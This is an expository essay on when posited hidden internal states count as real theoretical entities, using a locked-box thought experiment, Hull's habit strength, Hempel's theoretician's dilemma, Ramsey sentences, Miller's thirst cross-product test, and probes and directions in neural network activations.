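# Hidden internal states as theoretical entities, and how uniform they must be

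## What it means to posit a hidden internal state

A hidden internal state is a condition inside a system that nobody observes directly but that scientists assume exists because it would explain what the system does. Psychologists have explained drinking by thirst, linguists explain a speaker's judgements by a tacit grammar, and some researchers now explain a language model's answers by what the model believes. Philosophers of science ask when terms like "thirst" and "belief" refer to something real and when they only summarise behaviour. They also ask how similar the inner workings must be across occasions and individuals for the same term to apply.

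A locked box has four buttons on the front and two lamps on top. Buttons 1 and 2 have no visible effect when pressed. Button 3 lights the left lamp and button 4 lights the right one, sometimes red and sometimes green. After some hours, an experimenter finds that either lamp lights up red if button 1 was pressed more recently than button 2, and green if button 2 was pressed more recently. The pattern holds even if the experimenter waits a day before pressing button 3 or 4.

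If pressing button 3 on a box gives red on Monday and green on Tuesday, something other than the press must differ. Monday's press is over by Tuesday, so unless a past event can act across a day with nothing in between, the box carries some trace of it. This argument establishes at least one difference inside the box, but not what the difference consists of or whether there is one trace or several.

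A sceptic can reply that the rule "the colour follows the last press of 1 or 2" already predicts every lamp without assuming anything about the inside of the box. Positing a state (assuming that it exists because of what it would explain) is then useful only if it leads to predictions that the rule does not. Suppose the experimenter guesses that a steel ball rolls into a left or a right groove. Tilting the box should then change the colour, which the rule about buttons gives no reason to expect. The theoretician's dilemma is whether a posit that adds no such prediction is dispensable, a question that also arises for habit strength in rats. Engineers call this kind of set-up a black box, and Ashby (1956) devoted a chapter to it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*.

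A *theoretical entity* is something, such as an electron or a gene, that exists if a given theory is true and that explains observations without being directly observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) gives two criteria for calling a term theoretical. The first is that it refers to something unobservable. Rudolf Carnap pointed out that philosophers use "observable" only for what the senses take in without instruments or inference, while physicists also use it for quantities they can measure simply and directly, such as temperature. Carnap thought the difference was a matter of degree. The second criterion is that the term's meaning depends on a theory, as the meaning of "force" depends on Newton's laws. David Lewis made this relative to a theory, so that a term is theoretical for the theory that introduced it, and the evidence is described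 in terms that people already understood.

An *internal state* is a condition of a system that lies between its inputs and outputs and helps cause the outputs. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) deliberately apply the phrase to measured states, such as activity in a brain scan, that may or may not represent anything.

A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whatever causes it. Sugar has a disposition to dissolve in water, and after someone presses button 1, the box has a disposition to light red when someone presses button 3. We can be sure that a system has a disposition without knowing anything about its inside. A *realizer* is the particular physical or computational state that fills a given causal role in a given system. If the guess about the ball is right, the ball in its left groove is this box's realizer of the state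 that button 1 sets.

### What accepting a posit commits one to

Scientific realists recommend belief in the unobservable parts of our best theories as well as the observable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides this view into three commitments. The metaphysical commitment is that the world science investigates exists independently of minds. The semantic commitment is that claims about unobservable things are literally true or false, and the epistemological commitment is that the claims of our best theories amount to knowledge, at least approximately. A realist who accepts that button 1 sets a state in the box therefore believes that the state exists, whether or not anyone has ever thought of it. Realists rarely extend this belief to every theory. Entity realists, for instance, reserve it for things that experimenters understand well enough to manipulate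 and use to act on something else.

Instrumentalists treat theories as tools for predicting or organizing observations. *What Is Scientific Realism?* describes talk of theoretical entities, on this view, as a "useful fiction" or a "convenient shorthand". On the traditional version, words for unobservables have no meaning of their own, so the logical empiricists of the early twentieth century defined them in terms of things one can see. "Electron", for example, might mean a white streak in a cloud chamber. Similarly, "the box is in the red state" is short for "the last press was on 1, and button 3 will give red". Someone who accepts that sentence is committed only to a pattern of presses and lamps, not to anything inside the box. New tests are a problem for this reading. If tilting the box turns out to change the colour, the experimenter will want to say that she has found another way of affecting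 the same state, but on the shorthand reading she has changed what her words mean. Difficulties with this account of meaning were a major reason for the end of logical empiricism, though philosophers still use "instrumentalism" for looser views.

Constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), agrees with realism that claims about unobservables are literally true or false, but denies that accepting a theory requires believing those claims. It holds that science aims at empirical adequacy, and that "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*). A theory is empirically adequate if what it implies about observable things and events is true, including those that nobody ever observes. Accepting a theory also involves a practical commitment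 to keep working within it. Individual scientists are free to believe more, but van Fraassen holds that science does not require them to.

Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it with our unaided senses. A steel ball in the locked box is observable, since anyone who opened the box would see it. So a constructive empiricist who accepts the theory that the box contains a ball believes that the ball exists. If the theory posits an electric charge instead, she believes only that the theory is right about the lamps and everything else that people could see.

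The best-known argument for going further comes from Hilary Putnam, who held that unless realism is true, science could succeed as well as it does only by a miracle. Van Fraassen replies that there is nothing to explain, because only successful theories survive, just as only well-adapted organisms do. That may explain why the theories we still have are successful, but it leaves open why a particular theory works.

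Another reply is that success may be poor evidence of a theory's truth if the base rate of true theories is low, and nobody knows what that rate is. In the same way, a positive result on a medical test can be poor evidence of a rare disease. Suppose the test never misses the disease but gives a false alarm for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, testing a thousand people will produce one true positive and about a hundred false ones, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 1% chance of having it. John Worrall objects that this reply misrepresents the argument from success to truth by putting it in probabilistic form.

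Constructive empiricists also hold beliefs that go beyond the evidence. Gideon Rosen noted that what we have seen so far does not favour the claim that a theory is adequate to all phenomena over the claim that it is adequate to all phenomena observed so far. Van Fraassen grants this, but denies that taking the small risk of believing a theory empirically adequate obliges anyone to take the larger risk of believing it true.

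### Three kinds of uniformity

A posited state usually covers many occasions and often many systems, and people who agree that it exists can still disagree about how similar its instances must be to share the name. The categories and labels below are this report's own, not a standard taxonomy, and serve to distinguish the later cases.

*Uniformity within a system* means that the same inner state, read in the same way, operates in every situation the posit covers. In the box, both lamps may depend on a single ball, or button 1 may push two balls at once, one for each lamp. Both designs give the same colours for every press so far. With two balls, though, "the state that button 1 sets" refers to two states, and a sharp knock could move one ball without the other, leaving one lamp red and the other green. The uniformity criterion, which is a requirement of this kind on beliefs, belongs to the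 case of truth directions in language models.

*Uniformity across systems* means that different individuals or networks have the same kind of inner state behind the same behaviour. Suppose a second box gives exactly the same colours as the first but has an electronic switch instead of a ball. Each box may be uniform within itself, with one state behind both of its lamps, but the two boxes have different kinds of state behind the same behaviour.

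*Uniformity of role* means that inner states may differ in make-up but have the same causes and effects. Philosophers discuss such differences in make-up as multiple realization. For example, button 1 puts both the ball and the switch in one position, button 2 puts them in the other, and that position controls the lamps. Whether they share a role depends on which causes and effects are listed. Tilting moves the ball but not the switch, so they share a role if the list includes only buttons and lamps, but not if it also includes tilts.

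Internal states can also produce the same behaviour without playing the same role. A third box might print every press on a paper tape and, whenever someone presses button 3, search back for the latest 1 or 2. The colours are again the same. But the tape after "1, 2, 1" differs from the tape after a single "1", while the ball sits in the same groove both times. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) likewise observes that a task often has many possible solutions, so we can't tell which one a neural network has from its success at the task.

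### Activations, probes and directions

An artificial neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit computes one number from the numbers it receives, and that number is the unit's *activation* for the input in question. A layer of a thousand units turns every input into a list of a thousand activations, which is a vector, or a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to see what researchers do with such points. Here are invented activations for four words in a layer of two units:

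| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 | Unit 1 plus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| runs | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| remembered | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| remembers | 4 | 5 | −1 | 9 |

Neither unit by itself separates past from present. On unit 1, the present-tense words have activations of 1 and 4 and the past-tense words 2 and 5, so no cut-off separates them, and the same is true of unit 2. Subtracting unit 2's activation from unit 1's does separate them, giving 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. This difference is the product **v**·**a** of the vector **v** = (1, −1) and the activations **a** = (*a*₁, *a*₂). The vector **v** defines a *direction*, a line in the space of activations along which a property varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a direction the same way for any number of dimensions, as a vector whose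 product with the activations varies systematically with the property. The direction (1, 1) gives 3 for the short words and 9 for the long ones, so the same two units carry information about both tense and word length.

A *probe* is a small, separate model trained to read a property off a network's activations. Given the four words with their tenses, training might produce the weights 1 and −1 and the rule "past if the result is above zero". The researcher then tests the probe on words it was not trained on. If "sang" produces the activations (2.5, 1.2), the result is 1.3, so the probe correctly classifies the word as past. The weights 1 and −1.1 would also sort the original four words correctly, so those words alone do not determine a unique direction. This probe is a linear decoder, meaning that it only adds and subtracts weighted activations. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone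 who uses a linear decoder has already decided which information matters and which format counts as usable.

A probe can succeed even when the network does not use the property. Suppose this network reserves space for a word on a line of print, and its output depends only on the sum of the two units. A researcher changes the activations for "ran" from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the activations for "runs". The probe's answer changes from past to present, but the sum is still 3, so the network reserves the same space.

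These activations would not count as a representation of tense under the three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt from earlier work by Harding in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe could find it. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, so that an intervention on the activations can lead the network to mistake an input for one that has the property. The toy network's activations meet only the first condition for tense.

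Other researchers require less of a representation. On the most permissive conception that Baker and colleagues describe, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that machine learning uses the word so loosely that it no longer picks out an especially useful theoretical kind. Williams and colleagues find a similar problem with "feature", which is applied both to a component inside the model and to the property of the input that the component stands for. In the later cases, "feature" means the property that a network is supposed to represent, and "direction" means the line in activation space that researchers often identify with that property.

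### What one can and cannot observe in a network

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, repeat the run exactly, and change any number at any point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how odd it is for an empirical science to have this access while the variables that would explain the network's behaviour remain "unseen entities that we must posit and discover", much as subatomic particles were for physicists.

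An activation is unobservable in van Fraassen's strict sense, because people see only figures on a screen, but in the physicist's sense that Carnap describes, it is at least as observable as a temperature. On either usage, researchers have to infer that (2, 1) stands for the past tense, or that some pattern in a language model is a belief, from labelled examples, a choice of probe and the results of interventions. Lewis's distinction between terms understood before a theory and terms the theory introduces fits best here. People understood "the activation of unit 2" before they had any theory of what the network represents, and that theory introduced "the past-tense feature".

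The inference can go wrong if the probe is too powerful. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German examining the brain of someone who can't recognise a German verb. By piecing together the brain's responses to various combinations of letters, the mind-reader could find a pattern that occurs whenever the person sees a verb, even though only the mind-reader can recognise verbs. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple, and strengthen or weaken the patterns they find to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

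Even when that works, all three attitudes towards posits remain available. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) attributes a kind of realism to researchers who speak of discovering the factors that generated the data, and a rival view to those who describe representations as artifacts of the network's architecture and training objective. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build realism into their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their inner mechanisms. They require its explanations to consist of real entities rather than merely helpful idealisations. Goedecke says that a pattern exists only insofar as it is useful for prediction.

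The first cases are habit strength and thirst in rats, followed by the single variable behind test scores and the philosophers' examples of pain, jade and two speakers of a tiny language. The last cases come from artificial networks, and include small networks that store sentences or add numbers, and the truth directions and features of large language models.

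## Habit strength in rats and whether a hidden state is needed

A rat that has several times found food after pressing a bar will press it more readily the next time. Something from the training must last until then, just as something had to last in the box between Monday's button press and Tuesday's lamp. Clark Hull, an American psychologist who took Newtonian mechanics as his model of a good theory, called it *habit strength*. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he gave an equation for it:

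*H* = *M* × (1 − exp(−*kw*)) × exp(−*jt*) × exp(−*ut′*) × (1 − exp(−*iN*))

An experimenter can measure four of these quantities. *N* is the number of reinforcements (times a reward followed the response), *w* is the amount of the reward, *t* is the delay before it comes, and *t′* is the interval between the signal and the response. *M* is the upper limit of habit strength, and *k*, *j*, *u* and *i* are constants that fit the curves to the data. Since exp(−*x*) is 1 when *x* is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as *x* grows, the factors for amount and number rise from 0 towards 1, and the two factors for time fall from 1 towards 0. Experimenters had studied each factor separately, holding the others constant, and Hull multiplied the resulting curves together.

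In an invented example, *M* is 100, and the amount, delay and interval in one rat's training give factors of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying these together gives 36, the ceiling for this rat under this training. If each reward closes half of the remaining gap, habit strength is 18 after one reward, 27 after two and 31.5 after three. Hull assumed that, with hunger and other conditions constant, the measured strength of the response rises in a straight line with *H*, so anyone can check these numbers against the rat's behaviour.

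### Fifteen ways of writing one law

Is there anything in the rat that has the value 27? MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), two psychologists at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that Hull could have named other parts of the equation instead. They call the last factor "cumulative reinforcement", which depends only on the number of rewards. A psychologist who prefers this variable multiplies it by the ceiling that the other three factors determine. Another might combine amount with delay and call the result "reward value", then combine interval with number and call that "practice". For the invented rat after two rewards, the three vocabularies give:

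| Variables named | Values | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Habit strength | 27 | 27 |
| Ceiling, cumulative reinforcement | 36, 0.75 | 27 |
| Reward value, practice | 40, 0.675 | 27 |

MacCorquodale and Meehl count 15 equivalent sets of variables, one for each way of sorting four factors into groups. Every set yields the same prediction for every rat, because multiplying everything out leaves the same function of *w*, *t*, *t′* and *N*. An experiment that confirms Hull's equation therefore confirms all 15 equally. One can also write the response directly as a function of observable quantities, without naming anything in between.

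A defender of Hull might object that habit strength is a state of the animal, set up by training, whereas an arbitrary piece of the equation such as exp(*ut′*) is not. MacCorquodale and Meehl find this plausible but deny that the equation supports it. To make habit strength a state, Hull would have to add a claim that something exists, and he could do the same for exp(*ut′*), for instance by supposing that the signal leaves a fading trace in some circuit of nerves. Using the word "state" isn't enough. B. F. Skinner, Hull's contemporary, called emotion a "state of the organism" but specified it only by the stimuli that produce it and its effects on responses, so he too had named a relation among observables.

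### Resistance, electrons and surplus meaning

Physics has terms of both kinds. Saying that a wire has a certain electrical resistance means that a given voltage will produce a given current. Resistance is thus a disposition, and anyone who accepts the law relating voltage to current in the wire has already accepted its resistance. An electron, by contrast, is supposed to be a thing. Measurements support statements about electrons, but those statements mean more than any collection of measurements.

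The gas laws show the difference in the mathematics. At a constant temperature, the pressure of a gas times its volume is constant, or *PV* = *K*. In kinetic theory, this law follows from the hypothesis that a gas consists of small elastic particles that do not attract one another. A particle of mass *m* moving at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart hits a given wall every 2*L*/*v* seconds. Each hit changes its momentum by 2*mv*, so it exerts an average force of *mv*²/*L* on that wall. Adding up *n* particles moving in all three dimensions gives *PV* = *nmv*²/3, where *v*² is now an average. At a constant temperature, the average kinetic energy, *mv*²/2, stays the same, so *PV* does too.

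This argument does not work in reverse. Someone who knows only that *PV* equals a constant has no reason to break the constant up into a number of particles, a mass and a squared speed, and nothing in the law implies that particles exist. The symbols *m* and *v* do not stand for anything measured until the theorist explains that they are the mass and speed of particles hitting a wall. In Hull's equation, by contrast, an experimenter records *w*, *t*, *t′* and *N*, and habit strength comes from grouping them.

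MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed separate names for the two sorts of concept. An *intervening variable* is a quantity calculated from observed quantities, with no claim that any unobserved thing or process exists. Statements about it are true if and only if the observed laws are true. A *hypothetical construct* is a posited entity or process, and saying that it exists claims more than the laws it explains, which could hold even if it did not exist. They call this extra content "surplus meaning", a term borrowed from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If "habit strength" means only the product of four factors, it exists in the trivial sense that the law holds. If it also means a change in the nervous system, Hull's theory could be false even if all his curves were right.

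The same word can shift from one meaning to the other. Hull, for example, measured inhibition by how much of it is needed to cancel a given tendency to respond, and as an equation this is an intervening variable. But he also wrote that inhibition wears off because the bloodstream carries away an inhibitory substance. Similarly, psychoanalysts introduced "libido" as a general name for sexual needs, then later explained symptoms by saying that libido flows, is dammed up and returns to earlier channels. MacCorquodale and Meehl object that psychoanalysts added these properties without saying so, and that no known property of nervous tissue could correspond to a fluid under pressure, though they allow that some undiscovered neural process might have the same formal pattern. They do not object to libido being unobservable, since that objection would rule out much of physics.

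An intervening variable therefore only has to be convenient, since no one can accept the data and reject habit strength in the strict sense. A hypothetical construct, however, ought to be true, and it ought at least to be compatible with what anatomists and physiologists know. When MacCorquodale and Meehl say that such a construct exists, they mean it in the ordinary sense in which Singapore exists.

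An intervening variable can still involve a factual claim if it can be measured in several ways. Hull held that the speed of a response, its probability and its persistence after the rewards stop all depend on one quantity, which he called reaction potential. Apart from measurement error and moment-to-moment variation, the three measures should then be perfectly correlated. MacCorquodale and Meehl left open whether they are. But the claim that they are correlated is about observables, so someone can accept it without believing that the correlations have a common source in the rat.

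### Skinner's shortcut

Skinner thought that psychologists should do without inner states even if they are real. He argued for this in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), using the example of someone drinking a glass of water. The causal chain has three links: an outside event, such as a day without water, produces an inner condition, thirst, which produces drinking.

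Suppose that in the chain from water deprivation to thirst to drinking, each link determines the next. If thirst is a function *f* of the hours without water, and drinking is a function *g* of thirst, then drinking is *g*(*f*(hours)), which is a function of the hours alone. A psychologist who knows this function can predict drinking without mentioning thirst. She can also bring drinking about, because she can make an animal thirsty by withholding water or feeding it salt. This shortcut fails only if one link does not lawfully determine the next. Skinner did not deny that inner states exist, but he claimed that they are "not relevant in a functional analysis", meaning an account of behaviour in terms of the outside conditions that control it.

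Skinner also doubted that psychologists who mention thirst know anything about it. If they infer it from the drinking, then "he drinks because he is thirsty" redescribes the drinking. He said the same about "he smokes a great deal because he has the tobacco habit", where both halves report the same facts. If they infer thirst from the lack of water, they still need to know the history that they hoped to do without. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3*, he grants that nothing is wrong with inner explanations as such, but warns that "we can invent causes of this sort without fear of contradiction".

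This last complaint is stronger than the argument from the chain. If each link in the chain fixes the next, a direct law exists, but one can use it only if one knows the animal's history. If a rat came from another laboratory without records, a reading of its present condition would be useful. Skinner conceded that independent information about the middle link would be preferable for this reason, though he thought it was seldom if ever available. He also conceded that a technique for changing the middle link directly would give psychologists more control. His argument also concerns only a single chain, whereas the case of thirst depends on what happens when several causes and several effects might share one middle state.

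### The theoretician's dilemma

Hull had put a similar question to himself. If one equation can lead from the observable conditions to the observable response, why use several? The philosopher Carl Hempel turned the worry into a general argument, and Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. If the terms and principles of a theory serve their purpose, by establishing definite connections among observable phenomena, they are unnecessary, because laws that connect the observables directly could replace them.
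2. If they do not serve their purpose, they are surely unnecessary.
3. They either serve their purpose or do not.
4. So the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the first. Hempel tests it on a small example. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is false of some heavy woods and of hollow iron balls. A better rule introduces *specific gravity*, which is an object's weight divided by its volume, and states that a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. A hollow iron ball weighing 600 grams with a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres has a specific gravity of 0.6. Water has a specific gravity of 1, so the ball floats.

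The term "specific gravity" is easy to avoid. One can say that a solid floats if its weight divided by its volume is less than the liquid's weight divided by its volume, and every prediction stays the same. The first premise is true here because specific gravity is explicitly defined in terms of things people measure. The same is true of habit strength as Hull's equation defines it.

Hull kept habit strength because he thought a cause must exist when it acts. He found it hard to believe that a stimulus could affect the rat long after it had ceased, and habit strength supplies a cause in the present. Like the argument about the box, this supports only the belief that training leaves some trace. It gives no reason to measure that trace by the product *H* rather than by two quantities such as "reward value" and "practice". Edward Tolman, who introduced the term "intervening variable" into psychology,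 gave the more practical reason that the full function is too complicated to establish all at once. MacCorquodale and Meehl were not convinced, because an experimenter who has broken the function into parts must still test whether the parts combine as the theory implies.

Most theoretical terms in science have no explicit definition like that of specific gravity. Physicists may begin by saying that a mercury thermometer's reading indicates temperature, but they also want to use the term where mercury boils or freezes. If the reading were the definition, a new kind of thermometer would change what "temperature" means, just as the tilting test would for "the red state" of the box. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite concluded that a theory cannot grow unless its terms are free of such definitions. Hempel thought this too strong, because there is no logical fault in changing a definition. But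 he agreed that scientists usually treat their criteria as symptoms of an entity, and that this helps them find new criteria. It is harder to say whether science can do without terms that have only such partial links to observation. Logicians have proposed two methods for eliminating them.

### Craig's theorem and the Ramsey sentence

Suppose that a theory, together with an observation *O*₁, implies another observation *O*₂. Then the theory by itself implies "if *O*₁, then *O*₂", a sentence only about observables. The collection of all such sentences permits the same deductions from observation to observation as the theory does, without using theoretical terms. But the collection is infinite, and it is not yet an orderly theory with axioms that anyone could check.

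William Craig proved in 1953 that a theory's observational consequences can always be made into a theory of their own, with axioms that a finite procedure can recognise, provided that such a procedure can also recognise the original theory's axioms, vocabulary and rules of inference. One lists the consequences in the order in which a systematic search for proofs finds them. The usual method is then to take as the *n*th axiom the *n*th sentence on the list, written *n* times and joined by "and". To check a candidate, one counts the repetitions and looks at the corresponding place on the list. If the listed sentences themselves were the axioms, nobody could rule out a sentence that had not yet appeared, because it might appear later.

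Hempel accepts that Craig's theorem makes the first premise precise and proves it for deduction. But the resulting theory is useless in practice. It has infinitely many axioms even when a few would be enough, and Craig wrote that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight".

The other method comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. One replaces each theoretical term with a variable and puts "there is something such that" in front. If a theory *T* has theoretical terms *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ and observational terms *O*₁, …, *O*ₘ, its *Ramsey sentence* is

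∃*X*₁ … ∃*X*ₙ *T*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ, *O*₁, …, *O*ₘ)

where ∃ means "there is". A theory of the box, for instance, might run: "Any box whose last press was on 1 is in state *S*, and any box in state *S* gives red." Its Ramsey sentence is: "There is some property that any box has if its last press was on 1, and any box with that property gives red." The name *S* has gone, but the Ramsey sentence has the same observational consequences as the theory.

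Rudolf Carnap hit on the same idea in 1955 and thought it was new. As Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, recounts, he later opened his copy of Ramsey's book and found the passage, which he had underlined himself. Carnap used the method to split a theory into a factual part and a part that only fixes meanings. The factual part is the Ramsey sentence. The other part is the conditional "if the Ramsey sentence is true, then so is the theory", which for the box amounts to a decision to let "*S*" name whatever property does the job. (David Lewis's definition of mental terms by their causal roles, which the case of pain takes up, builds on this approach.)

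Hempel says that a Ramsey sentence gets rid of hidden states only in letter, since it still asserts that there are entities of the kind the theory posits. Other critics object that it asserts too little, an idea that goes back to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman's 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. In the example, the property of having been pressed last on button 1 satisfies the Ramsey sentence if every such box does give red, so the sentence is then true whatever the box contains. As Raatikainen presents the general objection in *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*, the Ramsey sentence of a consistent theory that fits the observations is almost trivially true so long as there are enough things in the world. The two criticisms are compatible, because the sentence does assert that some property exists, but this is almost trivial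 if any collection of objects counts as having a property in common. Philosophers still disagree about whether one can defend the Ramsey sentence by being stricter about what counts as a property.

### White phosphorus and inductive predictions

Both methods preserve what a theory implies about observations. Hempel answers the dilemma by pointing out that scientists also use theories to make predictions that are only probable. He imagines a theory of white phosphorus with seven statements. The first five give symptoms: white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. The sixth is that it has an ignition temperature of 30 °C. The seventh connects this temperature to observation, since anything that has it bursts into flame in air warmer than 30 °C. In this simplified theory, no set of observations is sufficient for something to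 be white phosphorus.

A chemist finds a lump with all five symptoms. It is probably white phosphorus, so it probably ignites at 30 °C, and she predicts that it will catch fire in a warm room. But if there were no white phosphorus and nothing had that ignition temperature, all seven statements would be true whatever we observed about how things smelled or burned. The theory therefore has no observational consequences except truths of logic. Craig's method would preserve only those, which can't be used to predict a fire.

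Hempel concludes that the dilemma falsely assumes that a theory's sole purpose is to establish deductive connections among observations, whereas a good theory also supports inductive predictions, brings economy and suggests further research.

Israel Scheffler developed the point against Ramsey sentences in the 1960s with a pair of theories. In the first, anything with a hidden property *T* has the observable properties *O*₁ and *O*₂. In the second, anything with *T* has *O*₁ but lacks *O*₂. Scheffler argued that if an object has *O*₁, the first theory supports the prediction that it has *O*₂ and the second supports the opposite. But the two theories' Ramsey sentences are both true by logic alone, because a property that nothing has would satisfy either. They are therefore logically equivalent and cannot support opposite predictions from the same evidence.

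Critics found a fault in the inference from *O*₁ to *O*₂, which Hempel's chemist also makes. She uses the rule that evidence supports any hypothesis that implies it, and then the rule that whatever supports a hypothesis also supports its consequences. Together, these rules let any statement support any other. "This rat is white and it will rain tomorrow" implies "this rat is white", so by the first rule the rat's colour supports the combined statement. By the second rule, it also supports the prediction of rain. Herbert Bohnert, Clifford Hooker and Wolfgang Stegmüller raised a different objection, that a theory with no observational consequences is untestable or empirically trivial and so cannot support predictions.

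The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto answered both objections in the early 1970s, and Raatikainen later revived his largely forgotten answer. Instead of inferring *T* from *O*₁ and then *O*₂ from *T*, Niiniluoto asked directly whether the theory and *O*₁ together support *O*₂. A small calculation shows how they can. Suppose an object has *O*₁, and before bringing in either theory we regard four cases as equally likely: it has both *T* and *O*₂, only *T*, only *O*₂, or neither. The probability of *O*₂ is then 1/2. Scheffler's first theory rules out the case with only *T*. Two of the three remaining cases have *O*₂, so its probability rises to 2/3. The second theory rules out the case with both, so the probability falls to 1/3. The Ramsey sentence rules out none of the cases, so the probability stays at 1/2.

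The first theory changes a prediction even though it has no observational consequences of its own. Bohnert, Hooker and Stegmüller thought this was impossible. According to Niiniluoto, their position requires both that such a theory is untestable and that an untestable theory cannot connect observations inductively, but no single sense of "testable" makes both claims acceptable. Raatikainen considers the repaired argument an insurmountable problem for the view that a Ramsey sentence captures all of a theory's content about the world.

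The repaired argument supports a narrower conclusion than the claim that theoretical terms are indispensable. The figure of 2/3 depends on the probabilities we started with, and an opponent could write down "objects with *O*₁ have *O*₂ two times in three" without mentioning *T*. But that would be a new empirical claim, not one that Craig's or Ramsey's method extracts from the theory. The theory also gives a reason for the figure, while the opponent would have to adopt it without one.

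Hempel's reply does not protect habit strength, as Hull's equation defines it, from elimination. White phosphorus escapes elimination because its symptoms do not define it, so a chemist who calls a lump white phosphorus risks being wrong, whereas someone who computes a habit strength of 27 from the training records takes no risk beyond the equation itself. For habit strength to be a hidden state, Hull has to claim something beyond the equation that could turn out false. He might claim that training produces a single lasting change in the nervous system, on which the speed, probability and persistence of the response all depend. Anything that weakened this change should then affect all three, even if it appears nowhere in his equations. If a drug made trained rats slower to respond but no less likely to respond or to persist, that would be evidence against the claim, though Hull's curves for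 undrugged rats could still be exactly right.

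## Thirst in rats and whether one state or several lie behind it

Hull's theory had several measures of a learned response but essentially one kind of cause, training. Thirst has several causes as well as several effects. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with a salt solution. To find out how thirsty the rat is, she can record how fast it presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, or how much bitter quinine she must add to the water before the rat refuses it. The American psychologist Neal Miller argued in the 1950s that this variety, unlike Skinner's single chain from deprivation to drinking, gives a reason to posit thirst.

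### Nine arrows or six

Miller counted the links that a theory of drinking needs between the three treatments and the three measures. Without a middle state, it needs nine, one from each treatment to each measure. If all the treatments work by changing the rat's thirst, it needs six, three from the treatments to thirst and three from thirst to the measures.

With one treatment and one measure, as in Skinner's example, the direct theory needs one link and the theory with thirst needs two, so thirst looks unnecessary. With two of each, both theories need four. In general, *m* treatments and *n* measures require *mn* direct links, or *m* + *n* links through a middle state. Ten of each would therefore require 100 direct links, or 20 through a middle state.

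Positing a single state of thirst reduces the number of links from nine to six, which alone is not evidence that thirst exists. But nine direct links can reproduce any table of results, because each entry has its own link, while six links through one state can reproduce only certain tables. Only the single-state account therefore risks being contradicted by the results.

### The cross-product test

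Suppose that treatment *i* changes the middle state by *a*ᵢ units, and that each unit of change in the state changes measure *j* by *b*ⱼ. The effect of the treatment on the measure is then *E*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ. For any two treatments *i* and *k* and any two measures *j* and *l*,

*E*ᵢⱼ × *E*ₖₗ = *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ*a*ₖ*b*ₗ = *E*ᵢₗ × *E*ₖⱼ

If we pick any two rows and two columns from the table of results and multiply the two entries on each diagonal, the two products must be equal, because they contain the same four factors. We can check this without knowing any of the *a*s or *b*s.

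In an invented example, withholding water raises thirst by 2 units, dry food by 1 and salt by 3. Each unit of thirst adds 4 to the rate of bar pressing, 3 to the amount drunk and 5 to the amount of quinine that the rat tolerates. The changes from a normal rat's behaviour are:

| Treatment | Bar pressing | Water drunk | Quinine tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No water | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Dry food | 4 | 3 | 5 |
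| Salt | 12 | 9 | 15 |

For no water and salt, and for pressing and drinking, the products 8 × 9 and 6 × 12 both equal 72. The two products are equal for all nine ways of choosing two rows and two columns.

Now suppose that the rats given salt drink only 5 units more than normal instead of 9. The same comparison gives 8 × 5 = 40 and 6 × 12 = 72, so the table fails. The four comparisons that involve the changed entry all fail, but the other five still hold, which suggests that something is peculiar about the effect of salt on drinking. Perhaps the injection makes the rats ill, so they drink less than their thirst would normally make them drink.

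Counting arrows understates how strict the test is. The six links have six strengths, but doubling every *a* and halving every *b* leaves the table unchanged, so only five numbers are free. The nine results must therefore satisfy four independent equations. With two treatments and two measures, there are four arrows either way, but a single state still imposes one equation, while direct links impose none.

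### Curves, side effects and damaged rats

The derivation assumes that each effect is proportional to the change in the state. Salt might make a rat three times as thirsty as dry food does, but the rat might not drink three times as much because its stomach fills up. The cross-products would then differ even though a single state produced all the effects.

Matching treatments avoids this assumption. Suppose a dose of salt makes rats press the bar exactly as fast as a day without water does. If pressing depends only on thirst and always rises with it, both groups are equally thirsty. They should therefore drink the same amount and tolerate the same amount of quinine, even if the relations between thirst and these measures are curved. A clear difference in either measure would count against a single state.

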